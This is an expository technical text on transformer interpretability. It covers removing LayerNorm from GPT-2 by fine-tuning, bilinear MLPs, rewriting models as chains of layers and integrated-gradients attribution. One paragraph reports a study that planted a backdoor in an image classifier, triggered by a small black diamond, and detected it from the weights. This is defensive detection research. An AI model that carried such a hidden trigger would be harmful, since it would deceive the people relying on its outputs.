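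GPT-2's last MLP contains "confidence neurons", which have large output weights but shift all the logits by about the same amount, so this shift barely changes the probabilities. However, these neurons can also increase the norm of the residual stream. This increases LayerNorm's divisor, which shrinks the differences between logits and makes the model less confident. If the divisor is held constant, the neurons appear to do almost nothing.

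Using one constant for all inputs is much riskier, because it changes the model. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) reports that doing so in every layer of GPT-2 small at once broke the model irreparably. The loss either stayed far above 20 or became NaN. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8.

Bushnaq and colleagues used a fourth treatment, which keeps the model intact and splits the normalisation into two layers of the graph. The first computes the variance and adds it to the stream as an extra feature, and the second divides everything else by the square root of the variance. With the mean already folded away, each entry connects only to itself and to the variance, so a stream of 128 numbers needs about 512 edges instead of 16,384.

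In the two-entry example, the head now has two routes to the output. Removing the head with the old divisor lowers the output by 0.849, and the fall in the divisor then raises it by 0.283, for a net drop of 0.566. If the divisor changed first, the output would rise by 0.495 and then fall by 1.061, so the split between the routes depends on the order. The variance is also a feature that Bushnaq and colleagues chose by hand and left out of their change of coordinates, and any path through it still connects everything to everything.

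The last treatment is to remove the division from a trained model by training it further (fine-tuning). Unlike the addition model, the result is a language model of useful size. It also has no division, whereas a model with a recorded divisor still does.

| Treatment | Effect on the model | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Train without normalisation | None to undo | Practical only for small models so far |
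| Fold the fixed parts into the weights | Same output | The division remains |
| Hold the divisor at its value for one input | Same output on that input | Hides effects that run through the divisor |
| Split into two layers | Same output | More layers, and one node that connects to everything |
| Remove by fine-tuning | A different model with a slightly higher loss | Computing time, unstable training and changed internals |

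### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

Heimersheim relied on an earlier observation that the standard deviation of the stream varies little between inputs, except at the first token and the end-of-text token. While fine-tuning the model, he replaced the standard deviation with a constant in one place at a time, letting the loss recover before the next replacement. The process used about 500 million tokens and took around two hours on one data-centre GPU. His best model had a loss of 3.000 on web text, compared with 2.966 for a GPT-2 small fine-tuned in the same way with LayerNorm. On The Pile, a broader collection of text, the gap was 0.05, which he estimated is roughly the increase in loss from shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters.

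A year later, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. After a short period of ordinary fine-tuning, they replaced the standard deviation before the first MLP with its average over the current batch, froze that value and trained until the loss, which usually jumped, had settled. They repeated this for every later MLP, then for the attention layers, and finally for the normalisation before the unembedding. In each attention layer, they handled the input to the queries and keys separately from the input to the values, because this made training more stable. GPT-2 small therefore needs 37 removals for its 25 normalisations.

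They also added a penalty to the loss during fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{aux} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\sigma_{b,s}-\hat\sigma)^2\big]$$

Here $\sigma_{b,s}$ is the standard deviation of the final stream at position $s$ of text $b$, $\hat\sigma$ is the average over ordinary tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty trains the model to keep its streams at a similar scale, so that dividing by a constant gives nearly the same result as dividing by the true standard deviation. An earlier version without the penalty worked on GPT-2 small but not on the larger models.

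The table gives the loss on held-out web text from the collection used for fine-tuning. The control is a LayerNorm model fine-tuned for the same number of steps. The last column gives the gap to the original model on text from The Pile, excluding sequences with tokens that never occur in the web text.

| Model | Original | Control | Without LayerNorm | Gap to control | Gap to original, filtered Pile |
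|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 | 0.096 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On web text, the models without LayerNorm beat the originals at every size, but only because they had extra training on similar text. Against the control, which is the fairer comparison, they did slightly worse at every size, and training for longer didn't close the gap.

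The averages also hide some bad failures. On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, but its median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01. The average was so high because the model was confidently wrong on a few sequences. Some training runs also failed completely, most often while Baroni and colleagues were removing the normalisation before the values, and the larger models needed expensive tuning.

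An earlier version of *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* concluded in its abstract that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The later conference version says only that LayerNorm isn't essential for comparable performance in the models tested. The later wording is better supported, since those models all belong to one old family and have at most 1.5 billion parameters.

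*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) provides one result on a somewhat different design, a model of GPT-2's size with different attention and activation functions. It reports that removing all 25 normalisations raised the loss by only 0.0087. BandNorm, a replacement for LayerNorm that the model used from the start of training, did worse by about 0.11.

### What removal changed for attribution

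Baroni and colleagues tested whether attributions become more accurate without LayerNorm. For direct logit attribution, they defined the true direct effect of a component $c$ as the change in the logits when one subtracts $c$ from the final stream $r$ and normalises again:

$$\mathrm{DE}(c) = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(r) - W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(r-c)$$

The usual estimate of an attention head's effect holds LayerNorm's divisor fixed. Across all attention heads in GPT-2 small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the estimate's average error was 49.07% of the average size of the true effect. The error was 57.85% in the fine-tuned control and 0% in the model without LayerNorm.

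The zero error is expected because the two calculations are identical when the divisor is constant. The 49% error is more useful because it shows how much they differ in an ordinary model. That figure depends on defining an effect by complete removal, which changes the residual stream's norm more than many other interventions do. Replacing a head's output with its average could well give a smaller error.

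Attribution patching was about equally poor with and without LayerNorm, although LayerNorm is supposed to make it less accurate. The gradients vanish when the patched change points in the same direction as the stream, as the zero total in the two-entry example illustrates. Baroni and colleagues used 480 prompts for indirect object identification and patched the whole residual stream before each block, where attribution patching is known to do badly. They compared the estimates with real activation patching in the original GPT-2 small, the control and the model without LayerNorm. Averaged over layers, the error was 0.026 higher without LayerNorm than in the control, with a standard deviation of 0.082 between layers.

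They conclude that the errors probably come from other non-linear steps, but they didn't test which. The softmax in attention and the GELU in the MLPs are the obvious candidates. The test also used only one task and one model size, and it replaced the whole stream, a large change that a linear estimate is likely to get wrong with or without LayerNorm. Removing LayerNorm might help more when patching single heads. There is no evidence yet that researchers who want better attribution patching should start by removing it.

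Removing LayerNorm also changes the model's internal mechanisms. In GPT-2 Medium, ablating the three main confidence neurons increased the loss of the original model but had no effect on the version without LayerNorm. That version was also overconfident, with the average entropy of its predictions falling from 2.86 to 2.53. The residual stream vector at the first token grows to a length of about 3,600 in models with LayerNorm but stays between about 300 and 500 in models without it. The share of heads that attend strongly to the first token fell less, from 55.3% to 45.3%. Baroni and colleagues therefore advise caution in using models without LayerNorm as stand-ins for the originals.

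### ReLU and GELU

For a given input, the addition model's MLP acts as a fixed matrix determined by which of its 512 ReLU neurons are on, so integrated gradients take little compute with ReLU. The matrix stays the same only until a neuron switches on or off.

GELU replaces ReLU's switch with a smooth curve, $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Multiplying the input by the gradient gives a ReLU neuron's output exactly, but this fails for GELU. At an input of 1, GELU outputs 0.841 and its gradient is 1.083, so the calculation overstates the output by 29%.

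When a neuron is off, ReLU's gradient is zero, but a smooth function such as GELU can give a gradient estimate with the wrong sign. Suppose a neuron receives −1 on the clean input and 2 on the corrupted one. With ReLU, its activation rises by 2, but the gradient estimate of the change is zero. With GELU, its activation rises by 2.11, but the curve slopes slightly downwards at −1, so the estimate is −0.25, which is easier to mistake for a real result than a zero.

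With either activation function, a researcher cannot tell what an MLP does from its weights alone, because each weight's effect depends on the neurons' pre-activations, which vary with the input.

### Bilinear MLPs

Many current language models use gated MLPs, which multiply two sets of numbers together:

$$\mathrm{GLU}(x) = P\big((Wx)\odot\sigma(Vx)\big)$$

Here $W$, $V$ and $P$ are weight matrices and $\sigma$ is an activation function, not a standard deviation. In the common SwiGLU version, $\sigma$ is a smooth function similar to GELU. A bilinear MLP leaves $\sigma$ out, so every output is a sum of products of two inputs. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, showed how to use this. For any output direction $u$, such as the row of the unembedding for one answer, the weights combine into a single symmetric matrix $Q$,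 which splits into separate terms:

$$u\cdot\mathrm{MLP}(x) = x^{\top}Qx = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i\cdot x)^2$$

The eigenvectors $v_i$ of $Q$ are orthogonal input directions, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the strength of its direction. If only a few eigenvalues are large, their eigenvectors explain the output on every possible input, with no need to run the model.

For example, take a layer that multiplies two entries of the stream, $x_1x_2$. It has two eigenvectors, one along the sum of the entries and one along their difference:

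$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1-x_2)^2$$

For the stream (3, 4), this is 12.25 − 0.25 = 12.

Such products suit the angle-doubling step of the Pizza algorithm, for which a ReLU layer needs many neurons. If the midpoint of the two numbers has coordinates $(X, Y)$, a bilinear layer can compute $X^2-Y^2$ and $2XY$, the coordinates of a point at exactly twice the angle. But these are also scaled by the square of the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 10 + 66 at frequency 1, that reduces the score of the correct answer from 0.014 to about 0.0002, so the layer would depend even more on other frequencies. Changing the activation function can therefore change the algorithm as well as how easy it is to interpret.

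Pearce and colleagues tested the method on a problem with a known answer. They used a public challenge in which people had to work out the hidden rule a network used to label images of handwritten digits. The rule was whether an image resembled a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. Earlier solvers had needed the data and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same labelling task and found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector showed the target picture. The result is clear, but it concerns a replacement network, because the method doesn't work on the original one.

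The evidence from language models is weaker. In a six-layer model trained on simple stories, researchers traced how a word such as "not" combines with a negative word such as "bad" to make positive words more likely. An estimate from the two largest eigenvectors correlated at 0.66 with the activation of the feature they studied, and at 0.76 on inputs where that feature was active. They say they cherry-picked this circuit. They also had to get the features from sparse autoencoders, so the analysis still depended on data. A one-layer model avoids this because the rows of the unembedding can serve as output directions.

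In bilinear layers, any division of credit between two interacting entries is also a convention. The weights show exactly that the entries interact, but not how to split their product. For $x_1x_2$ at (3, 4), setting either entry to zero lowers the output by 12, and each entry times its gradient is also 12, so both methods assign a total of 24 to an output of 12. Integrated gradients from zero assign 6 to each entry.

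A small model may also need biases. Without them, a bilinear layer can represent only products of pairs of inputs, and Pearce and colleagues found that this hurt performance on some toy tasks. Biases add linear and constant terms, but training often failed to make good use of them.

### Comparing whole models from their weights

*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from single layers to whole networks. It replaces the softmax in attention with the product of two linear attention patterns, so that the entire network becomes a polynomial. This makes it possible to calculate a similarity score between two networks from their weights alone. The score equals 1 only if the networks compute the same function up to a positive factor, and it does not depend on the order of their neurons.

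They trained an image classifier with a backdoor that made it answer "9" when an image contained a small black diamond. Comparing outputs on normal images did not reveal the backdoor, but the new score detected it and located it in the output for 9. They also trained a single bilinear layer on modular addition. It grokked, and the score showed that the network kept reorganising after test accuracy had reached its maximum, with its frequencies settling only near the end of training. This agrees with earlier evidence that accuracy is a poor guide to when a circuit has finished forming.

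The score has a drawback for a task with few inputs, because it compares functions over all input vectors and most of those vectors can't be produced by any pair of numbers. Two addition models that use different frequencies could both answer all 12,769 questions correctly and still get a low score. A low score shows that the functions differ, but not that either model is wrong or that the difference matters for the task.

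### The cost in performance

Any of these functions works for a toy task, but their effect on loss matters if results are meant to carry over to language models. Pearce and colleagues trained six-layer models with about 30 million parameters and compared their losses.

| | Bilinear | Gated ReLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of passes through the data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

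The SwiGLU model reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% fewer passes, but the bilinear model was faster per pass, so the difference almost disappeared when training time was equal. Earlier experiments found that bilinear layers did better than ordinary ReLU MLPs.

Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, got a similar result with models of about 500 million parameters. Bilinear and SwiGLU MLPs did about equally well, and a model that also replaced the softmax in attention needed about 4% more data. However, the bilinear attention had more parameters, and the polynomial versions did much worse in smaller models. Riggs suspects that the settings he borrowed favoured ordinary attention in those smaller models. Overall, he estimates that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax.

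Fine-tuning can convert a trained model's MLPs into bilinear ones. Pearce and colleagues did this with TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, by gradually making its activation function linear. After 400 million tokens of fine-tuning, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy with ordinary fine-tuning, and the gap was still shrinking. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, therefore goes too far in saying that a bilinear MLP requires training from scratch because deployed models use gates with an activation function.

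Removing normalisation may not combine well with switching to a gated or bilinear MLP. In a later post, *If you're interpreting less than 1B parameter models*, Riggs warns that the GPT-2 results might not carry over to gated MLPs. Ignoring biases, doubling the input to a bilinear layer quadruples its output, while a ReLU layer's output only doubles, so activations in a residual stream without normalisation could grow out of control more easily. Nobody seems to have tried removing normalisation from a gated language model yet.

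| Activation | From the weights | From gradients | Performance in language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Only once we know which neurons are on | Exact until a neuron switches, zero when it is off | Behind gated versions |
| GELU | No exact description | Approximate, sometimes with the wrong sign | The standard in GPT-2 |
| SwiGLU | No exact description | Approximate | Best in the comparisons above |
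| Bilinear | Every interaction between pairs of inputs | Exact slope, but credit for products is ambiguous | Close to SwiGLU |

### Which combination to train

The original addition model is still the best choice for a first test because it has no normalisation divisor or curved activation function to confuse the results. If a method works there, the next step is to add LayerNorm while keeping ReLU, then to use GELU without LayerNorm, and finally to combine the two, so that a failure can be traced to one particular change. Yildirim's experiments show that addition models with LayerNorm can still learn the task, but each new version needs its own check that the logits depend on a few frequencies.

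A bilinear version is most useful for testing attributions, because you can read from the weights exactly which pairs of inputs interact. If a method reports a strong edge into the MLP from a direction that has no interactions in $Q$ for any output, the method is wrong. The network can still be hard to understand, even with the exact formula. Riggs, who argues for these models, says he still finds even toy algorithmic tasks hard to reverse-engineer in them and can't yet interpret one the size of GPT-2 small.

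## Rewriting the transformer as a chain of layers

To turn a trained transformer into a chain, a researcher chooses where to cut the network, collects at each cut all the values that later layers need, and rewrites the biases as ordinary weights. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the procedure in the appendices to their paper. Their code, *rib (LIB)*, loads a trained model, converts it to the chain form, folds in the biases, and then builds the graph. Before calculating any attributions, the researcher can check that the original and converted models give the same outputs.

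### Choosing where to cut

A cut separates the operations before it from those after it. Bushnaq and colleagues want a "causal cut", one that every path from the input to the output passes through. The numbers at the cut and the weights of the later layers must be enough to finish the calculation.

The documentation page *transformer blocks* lists the operations in a standard block: normalisation, attention, addition to the residual stream, normalisation again, the MLP and a second addition. Right after either addition, the residual stream holds everything the later layers use, so a cut between layers can be small there. A cut anywhere else also has to include what the skip connection carries around the operation.

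Bushnaq and colleagues cut the addition model after the embedding, after attention and just before the unembedding. Their fuller graphs also show the output. They draw all 113 logits as a single node because the connections to each are roughly the same. GPT-2 small has 72 steps across its 12 blocks. Each block has six, four of which come from splitting its two normalisations in half.

More cuts make each step simpler but the graph longer. Without a cut inside the MLP, one edge across it can combine the effects of all 512 neurons.

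The position of a cut also affects which directions look important. In all five addition models, PCA found directions just before the unembedding that varied between inputs but had no connection to the output. PCA ranks directions only by how much activations vary along them, so it can pick out directions that the unembedding ignores. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem right after the ReLUs, where another matrix comes next. They note that one could argue for running PCA after such a matrix instead.

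Wherever the transformer is cut into steps, a step of the chain may not match a single step of the algorithm the model implements. The post *Collection of some mech interp knowledge about transformers* notes that a computation can be spread over several layers.

### What each cut has to hold

With biases folded in, every cut also contains a constant, the number 1. The addition model then has these sizes:

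| Cut | Contents | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| After the embedding | Stream and constant at each of three positions | 3 × 129 = 387 |
| After attention | Stream $r_1$ and constant at "=" | 129 |
| Inside the MLP, after the ReLU | Stream $r_1$, 512 neurons and constant at "=" | 641 |
| After the MLP | Stream $r_2$ and constant at "=" | 129 |

After attention, we can drop the first two positions, because neither the MLP nor the unembedding moves information between positions. In a language model that predicts a token at every position, each cut has to keep all positions.

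The cut inside the MLP is the largest because two things run in parallel there. The neurons hold the MLP's intermediate results, and the skip connection carries $r_1$ past them. The next step adds the two together:

$$r_2 = r_1 + W_{out}\,m + b_{out}$$

Here $m$ stands for the 512 neuron activations and $b_{out}$ for the MLP's output bias. If the cut contained only the neurons, the next layer would have to recover $r_1$ from them. This is often possible, since each active neuron gives one equation and 128 independent equations are enough. But the original network never solves these equations, so the graph would include a computation that the model doesn't perform.

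In deeper models, information can stay in the residual stream for many layers before it is used. An induction head, for example, relies on an earlier head to store information about "Ada" at the position of "Lovelace". If there is an MLP between the two heads, any cut through the model at that MLP has to include this information, even if the MLP never uses it.

Bushnaq and colleagues join the activations of the parallel parts into one vector. LIB then computes new axes for the whole vector, so a single feature at the cut inside the MLP can mix entries of the residual stream with neurons.

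A cut that carries the whole residual stream also carries information that no later layer uses. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for this unused information between attention and the MLP by counting features with incoming edges but no outgoing ones, among the first 25 features in each of the five addition models. They found 14 with PCA and 3 with LIB, which drops directions that don't affect the next layer. They describe the count as rough and expect some false positives.

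### Folding in the biases

A bias is a fixed number that a layer adds whatever its input. To fold it in, Bushnaq and colleagues put a 1 at the top of the activation vector and make the bias an extra column of the weight matrix:

$$\mathbf{f}^{l} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ \mathbf{f}^{l}_{orig} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^{l} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ \mathbf{b}^{l}_{orig} & W^{l}_{orig} \end{pmatrix}$$

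The top row copies the 1 into the next layer. The rows below multiply the bias by 1 and add it to the usual result. With a weight of 2, a bias of 3 and an input of 5,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 3 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 13 \end{pmatrix}$$

which matches 2 × 5 + 3.

For the MLP of the addition model, the matrices also have to pass the stream along. With $b_{in}$ for the bias of the neurons and $I$ for the identity matrix, which copies its input, the first half of the MLP is

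$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ r_1 \\ z \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & I \\ b_{in} & W_{in} \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ r_1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad m = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$$

and the second half is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ r_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ b_{out} & I & W_{out} \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ r_1 \\ m \end{pmatrix}$$

The first matrix is $641 \times 129$, and the second is $129 \times 641$. The ReLU applies only to the 512 entries of $z$. If it applied to the whole vector, it would also set every negative entry of the carried stream to zero.

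After folding, a layer returns zero when its whole input, including the constant, is zero. This simplifies the attributions, because a layer with an unfolded bias would produce some output that can't be attributed to any of its inputs.

The constant also allows a matrix to subtract an average. If a feature has an average of 3 over the data and a value of 5 on one input, then

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

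Bushnaq and colleagues centre the activations in this way before they run PCA. The first row holds the constant 1, whose average is also 1, so their general formula as printed would reduce it to 0. They write elsewhere that they want to keep the constant unchanged, so an implementation should leave that row out of the subtraction.

### Keeping the constant at 1

The constant multiplies every folded bias, so if it changes, all later biases change too. The paper's formula for a folded layer applies the activation function to the whole vector, including the constant. ReLU leaves the constant unchanged because ReLU(1) = 1.

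But GELU(1) is about 0.84. If the constant went through GELU in every MLP, it would fall to about 0.67 after the second and 0.50 after the third. After the 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small, it would be about 0.0025, and the folded biases in the final layers would have almost no effect.

There are two easy ways to keep the constant at 1 when the MLP uses GELU. The code can route the constant around the activation function, as it does with the carried stream, or it can replace the 1 in the top left corner of the weight matrix with about 1.144, because GELU(1.144) is almost exactly 1. Anyone who uses *rib (LIB)* or similar code on a model with GELU should check which method it uses and print the constant after each MLP to confirm that it works.

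An attention head preserves a constant entry of 1 because its attention weights add up to 1. But if both the residual stream and the attention output include this constant, adding them gives 2, so only one of them should contribute to that entry.

### How the chain differs from a component graph

Researchers more often draw a transformer as a graph of components, with an edge from each component to every later one. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, used such a graph for a transformer with two standard blocks. They trained it on sequences in which the next of ten states depends on the current one, according to probabilities that the model has to infer or recall. The graph has six nodes: the embedded state, two attention layers, two MLPs and the output. The first attention layer can receive input from one earlier node, the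 first MLP from two, and so on up to the output, which can receive input from five:

$$1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15$$

Gibson and colleagues also separated the queries, keys and values in each attention layer. Each attention layer then has three inputs instead of one, so counting the same way gives 23 edges.

They recorded the vector that each edge carried, replaced one vector at a time with its average over a batch of inputs, and measured how much the prediction changed. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024) avoid a separate run for each edge by scoring the edges with attribution patching, and then remove the least important ones. So having many edges is not a major problem as long as the nodes are whole components.

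The chain needs five sets of edges for the same two blocks, one between each pair of neighbouring cuts. For GPT-2 small, it needs 25 sets instead of 325. The difference matters more once each node splits into many features. If every layer held 768 features, the chain would have about 15 million possible edges, compared with about 192 million for a graph that connects every pair of layers.

Long edges would also count some influence twice. Each node in the chain is a feature of everything present at one cut, so the first cut can influence the third only through the second, and the edges between neighbours already cover that influence. In a component graph, by contrast, each node is a separate contribution to the stream, so an edge can represent a direct effect on a later component.

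According to *rib (LIB)*, the chain form also lets a researcher build the graph around any section of a language model and analyse that section on its own. This works because the activations at the section's first cut contain everything it needs from earlier layers.

A drawback of the chain is that it hides which component wrote what. In the addition model, the stream after attention is the sum of $r_0$ and the outputs of four heads. An edge from the embedding to this cut combines the effects of all four heads, so we can't tell from it whether an effect came from head 2 or head 3. To separate the heads, a researcher can add a cut just before they write to the stream. This cut would hold 257 numbers: 32 for each of the four heads, 128 for the stream and one for the constant.

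Skip connections are also harder to see in the chain. In one circuit that Gibson and colleagues found, the first attention layer computes how often each state has occurred so far, and the first MLP turns these frequencies directly into a prediction. In the component graph, one edge runs from the first MLP to the output. In the chain, the same information appears after the first MLP and then at the nodes after the second attention layer and the second MLP, which only pass it along to the output.

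In GPT-2 small, information that goes straight from the embedding to the unembedding would pass through 24 such nodes, even with only one cut after each attention layer and MLP. The extra cuts for normalisation add more nodes. In the GPT-2 block that Bushnaq and colleagues plotted, the normalisation edges were mostly one-to-one, apart from those to and from the variance. A researcher could merge the one-to-one edges into single lines to make the graph easier to read.

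Pass-through nodes aren't always this easy to recognise. In the original coordinates, an unchanged entry of the stream has one edge, to its own copy. LIB chooses new axes at every cut, and if they differ from the previous ones, an unchanged entry can be spread over several features. The graph then shows many edges where the network has only copied a number. To check whether a group of edges is just a copy, a researcher can convert them back to the original coordinates and see whether they form an identity matrix.

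### When attention and the MLP run side by side

In models with parallel blocks, such as GPT-J and the Pythia family, the MLP can't receive anything from the attention layer beside it, which removes one edge per block from the component graph:

| Receiving component | Incoming edges, standard blocks | Incoming edges, parallel blocks |
|---|---|---|
| First attention layer | 1 | 1 |
| First MLP | 2 | 1 |
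| Second attention layer | 3 | 3 |
| Second MLP | 4 | 3 |
| Output | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 15 | 13 |

These two edges can matter a lot. If the addition model had a parallel block, its MLP would read only $r_0$ at the "=" position. This vector is the same on every input, so the MLP could only add a constant to the logits, and attention would have to solve the task alone. A parallel version of the model would therefore need at least two blocks for its MLPs to help.

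The layout also changes what a cut between attention and the MLP has to hold. In a standard block, the updated stream is enough, because the MLP and the final sum both use it. In a parallel block, the MLP still needs the old stream, so the cut must keep the old stream and the attention output separate. At the width of the addition model, this takes 257 numbers per position, compared with 129 in a standard block.

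Treating a parallel block as a single step from one stream to the next is simpler. The two blocks then need only three sets of edges, including the one to the output, but each set combines the effects of attention and the MLP. To separate them, a researcher can add a cut through the middle of both attention and the MLP. At the addition model's dimensions, this cut would hold 769 numbers per position, with 128 from the heads, 512 from the neurons, 128 from the old stream and one constant.

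### Checking the converted model

The basic check is to run both models on the same inputs and compare their logits. For the addition model, this is possible for all 12,769 inputs. The logits won't match exactly, because the chain may add numbers in a different order and computers round after every operation. Running both models in double precision shows whether rounding causes the differences, because rounding errors become hundreds of millions of times smaller while a real mistake stays about the same size.

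Accuracy is too weak a test of whether a conversion preserves the original model's computation. The addition model gets every answer right even without the skip connection around the MLP, so if a conversion dropped that connection, we could detect the error only by comparing logits.

The activation function can cause smaller discrepancies. GELU has two common versions, an exact one and an approximation, which give 0.84134 and 0.84119 at an input of 1. Some software uses the approximation by default, including the MLP module in Kauldron, a library for training neural networks. If the original model uses one version and the converted model uses the other, their logits will differ slightly in every run, even in double precision.

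Matching logits don't prove that the cuts are complete. Suppose the code keeps $r_1$ in memory and the second half of the MLP reads it from there instead of from the cut. The output is still correct, but an attribution method that uses only the values at the cut misses the effect of the stream.

A swap reveals this mistake. The researcher runs the chain on [50, 70, =], replaces all 641 numbers at the cut with those from [10, 66, =], and lets the chain finish. The logits must match those for 10 + 66. If a later layer has read $r_1$ from memory, the logits will depend on both inputs. The researcher has to compare the logits here too, because this model hardly needs the skip connection and its most likely answer may still be 76.

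The swap can't detect a hidden connection that carries the same values on every input, such as one from $r_0$ at the "=" position. A second test uses gradients. The researcher treats the values at the cut as a new input, disconnected from the earlier layers, and computes the gradient of the logits with respect to the embedding. If a gradient exists, some path goes around the cut.

Each of the common mistakes has a test that exposes it:

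| Mistake | Effect | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The cut inside the MLP leaves out the stream | Logits change, but accuracy may not | Compare logits on all inputs |
| The activation function also acts on the carried stream | Its entries change on the way through | Compare the stream before and after the step |
| The constant goes through GELU, doubles in an addition or disappears in centring | Later biases have the wrong size | Print the constant at every cut |
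| A bias stays in its layer and never enters the matrix | Logits match, but attributions miss the bias | Set the whole input to zero, including the constant, and check for an output of zero |
| The code folds a bias in and also leaves it in place | The bias counts twice | Compare logits, then run the zero test |
| The skip connection carries the normalised stream | Later layers add to the wrong vector | Compare the stream after the first block |
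| The code treats a parallel block as a standard one | The MLP reads attention output it should not receive | Compare the stream after the first block |
| A later layer reads a saved value from before the cut | Logits match, but attributions are incomplete | Swap the whole cut, then check for gradients that bypass it |

If the logits disagree, the faulty step can be found by comparing the two models' streams at each cut, starting from the input. The fault is in the step just before the first cut where the streams differ.

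Tests on a trained model can miss mistakes in parts that have little influence on the output. If the biases are all zero, for instance, the logits will match even if the constant is wrong. The tests are therefore worth repeating on a copy with random weights and random, nonzero biases. The copy can't add, but its original and rewritten forms should still produce the same logits, and its skip connections and biases are unlikely to be small enough to hide an error.

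## Computing attributions between adjacent layers

Once the chain gives the same logits as the original model, Bushnaq and colleagues use integrated gradients to assign a number to each edge of the interaction graph, one step of the chain at a time. The edges connect features of their Local Interaction Basis (LIB).

### Integrated gradients between two layers

Let $f$ be the activations at one cut and $F$ the function that turns them into the activations at the next. On a single input, the influence of feature $j$ on the next cut's feature $i$ is

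$$A_{ij} = f_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial z_j}\bigg|_{z=\alpha f} d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1, the vector $\alpha f$ moves in a straight line from the zero baseline to the actual activations $f$. The method averages the gradient along this line and multiplies the average by the value of feature $j$.

Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a 2024 post based on the LIB work, defends this choice with five properties.

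| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions |
| Completeness | The attributions for feature $i$ add up to its value |
| Sensitivity | A feature that $F_i$ doesn't depend on gets zero |
| Linearity | If $F_i$ is a weighted sum of two functions, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs |
| Consistency under changes of coordinates | If the activation vector lies along one axis, that axis gets the whole attribution |

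The last property matters for LIB, which changes the axes at every cut. For example, integrated gradients split the product of two entries at (3, 4) into 6 and 6. If we rotate the axes so that the first one points along the vector, the coordinates become (5, 0) and the first axis gets all 12.

The post claims that only integrated gradients have all five properties, but its argument has a gap. The argument uses the first four properties to show that an attribution must average gradients along some path from the baseline, or along a mixture of paths, and the fifth to rule out every path except the straight one. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) reports that earlier uniqueness claims of this kind have counterexamples. Its version of the first step also requires that no input get a negative attribution if moving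 the inputs towards their actual values never lowers the output. The paper also proves that several other sets of properties single out integrated gradients, so the method still has a sound mathematical basis.

A commenter under the post argues that no sensible method can satisfy completeness. A reply defends it, arguing that attributions need some bound to count as attributions. In practice, completeness is useful for checking the arithmetic, but it doesn't guarantee that removing an edge with a large attribution has a large effect.

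### How a folded bias changes the numbers

Take a neuron that computes ReLU(2x − 1). At x = 1, its output is 1.

If the bias stays in the layer, the path runs from x = 0 to x = 1. The gradient is 0 for the first half, where the neuron is off, and 2 for the second half, where the neuron is on. The average gradient is 1, so x gets an attribution of 1.

If we fold the bias into a constant input $c = 1$, the neuron computes ReLU(2x − c), and the path scales both inputs together. The neuron's input is then $2\alpha - \alpha = \alpha$, which is positive at every point after the start, so the neuron stays on. The attribution is now 2 for x and −1 for the constant.

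Folding has doubled the attribution of x, although the neuron computes the same thing in both cases and both sets of attributions add up to the output. This doesn't violate implementation invariance, because the folded neuron is a function of two inputs instead of one.

Removing x lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the unfolded attribution matches the ablation and the folded one is twice as large. The two versions agree when the bias doesn't keep the neuron off. For ReLU(2x + 1) at x = 1, the attribution to x is 2 either way. But the output is 3, and without folding, the remaining 1 isn't attributed to any input. This is why *rib (LIB)* requires folded biases for its attributions.

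### The choice of baseline

Zero is an odd baseline for a network that never produces zero activations. The average activation is a natural alternative, but a layer given its average input doesn't generally produce its average output. Suppose x is 0 on half the inputs and 1 on the other half, and a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(2x − 1). The neuron's average output is 0.5, but its output at the average x of 0.5 is 0. At x = 1, the attributions from the average baseline therefore add up to 1, although the neuron is only 0.5 above its own average.

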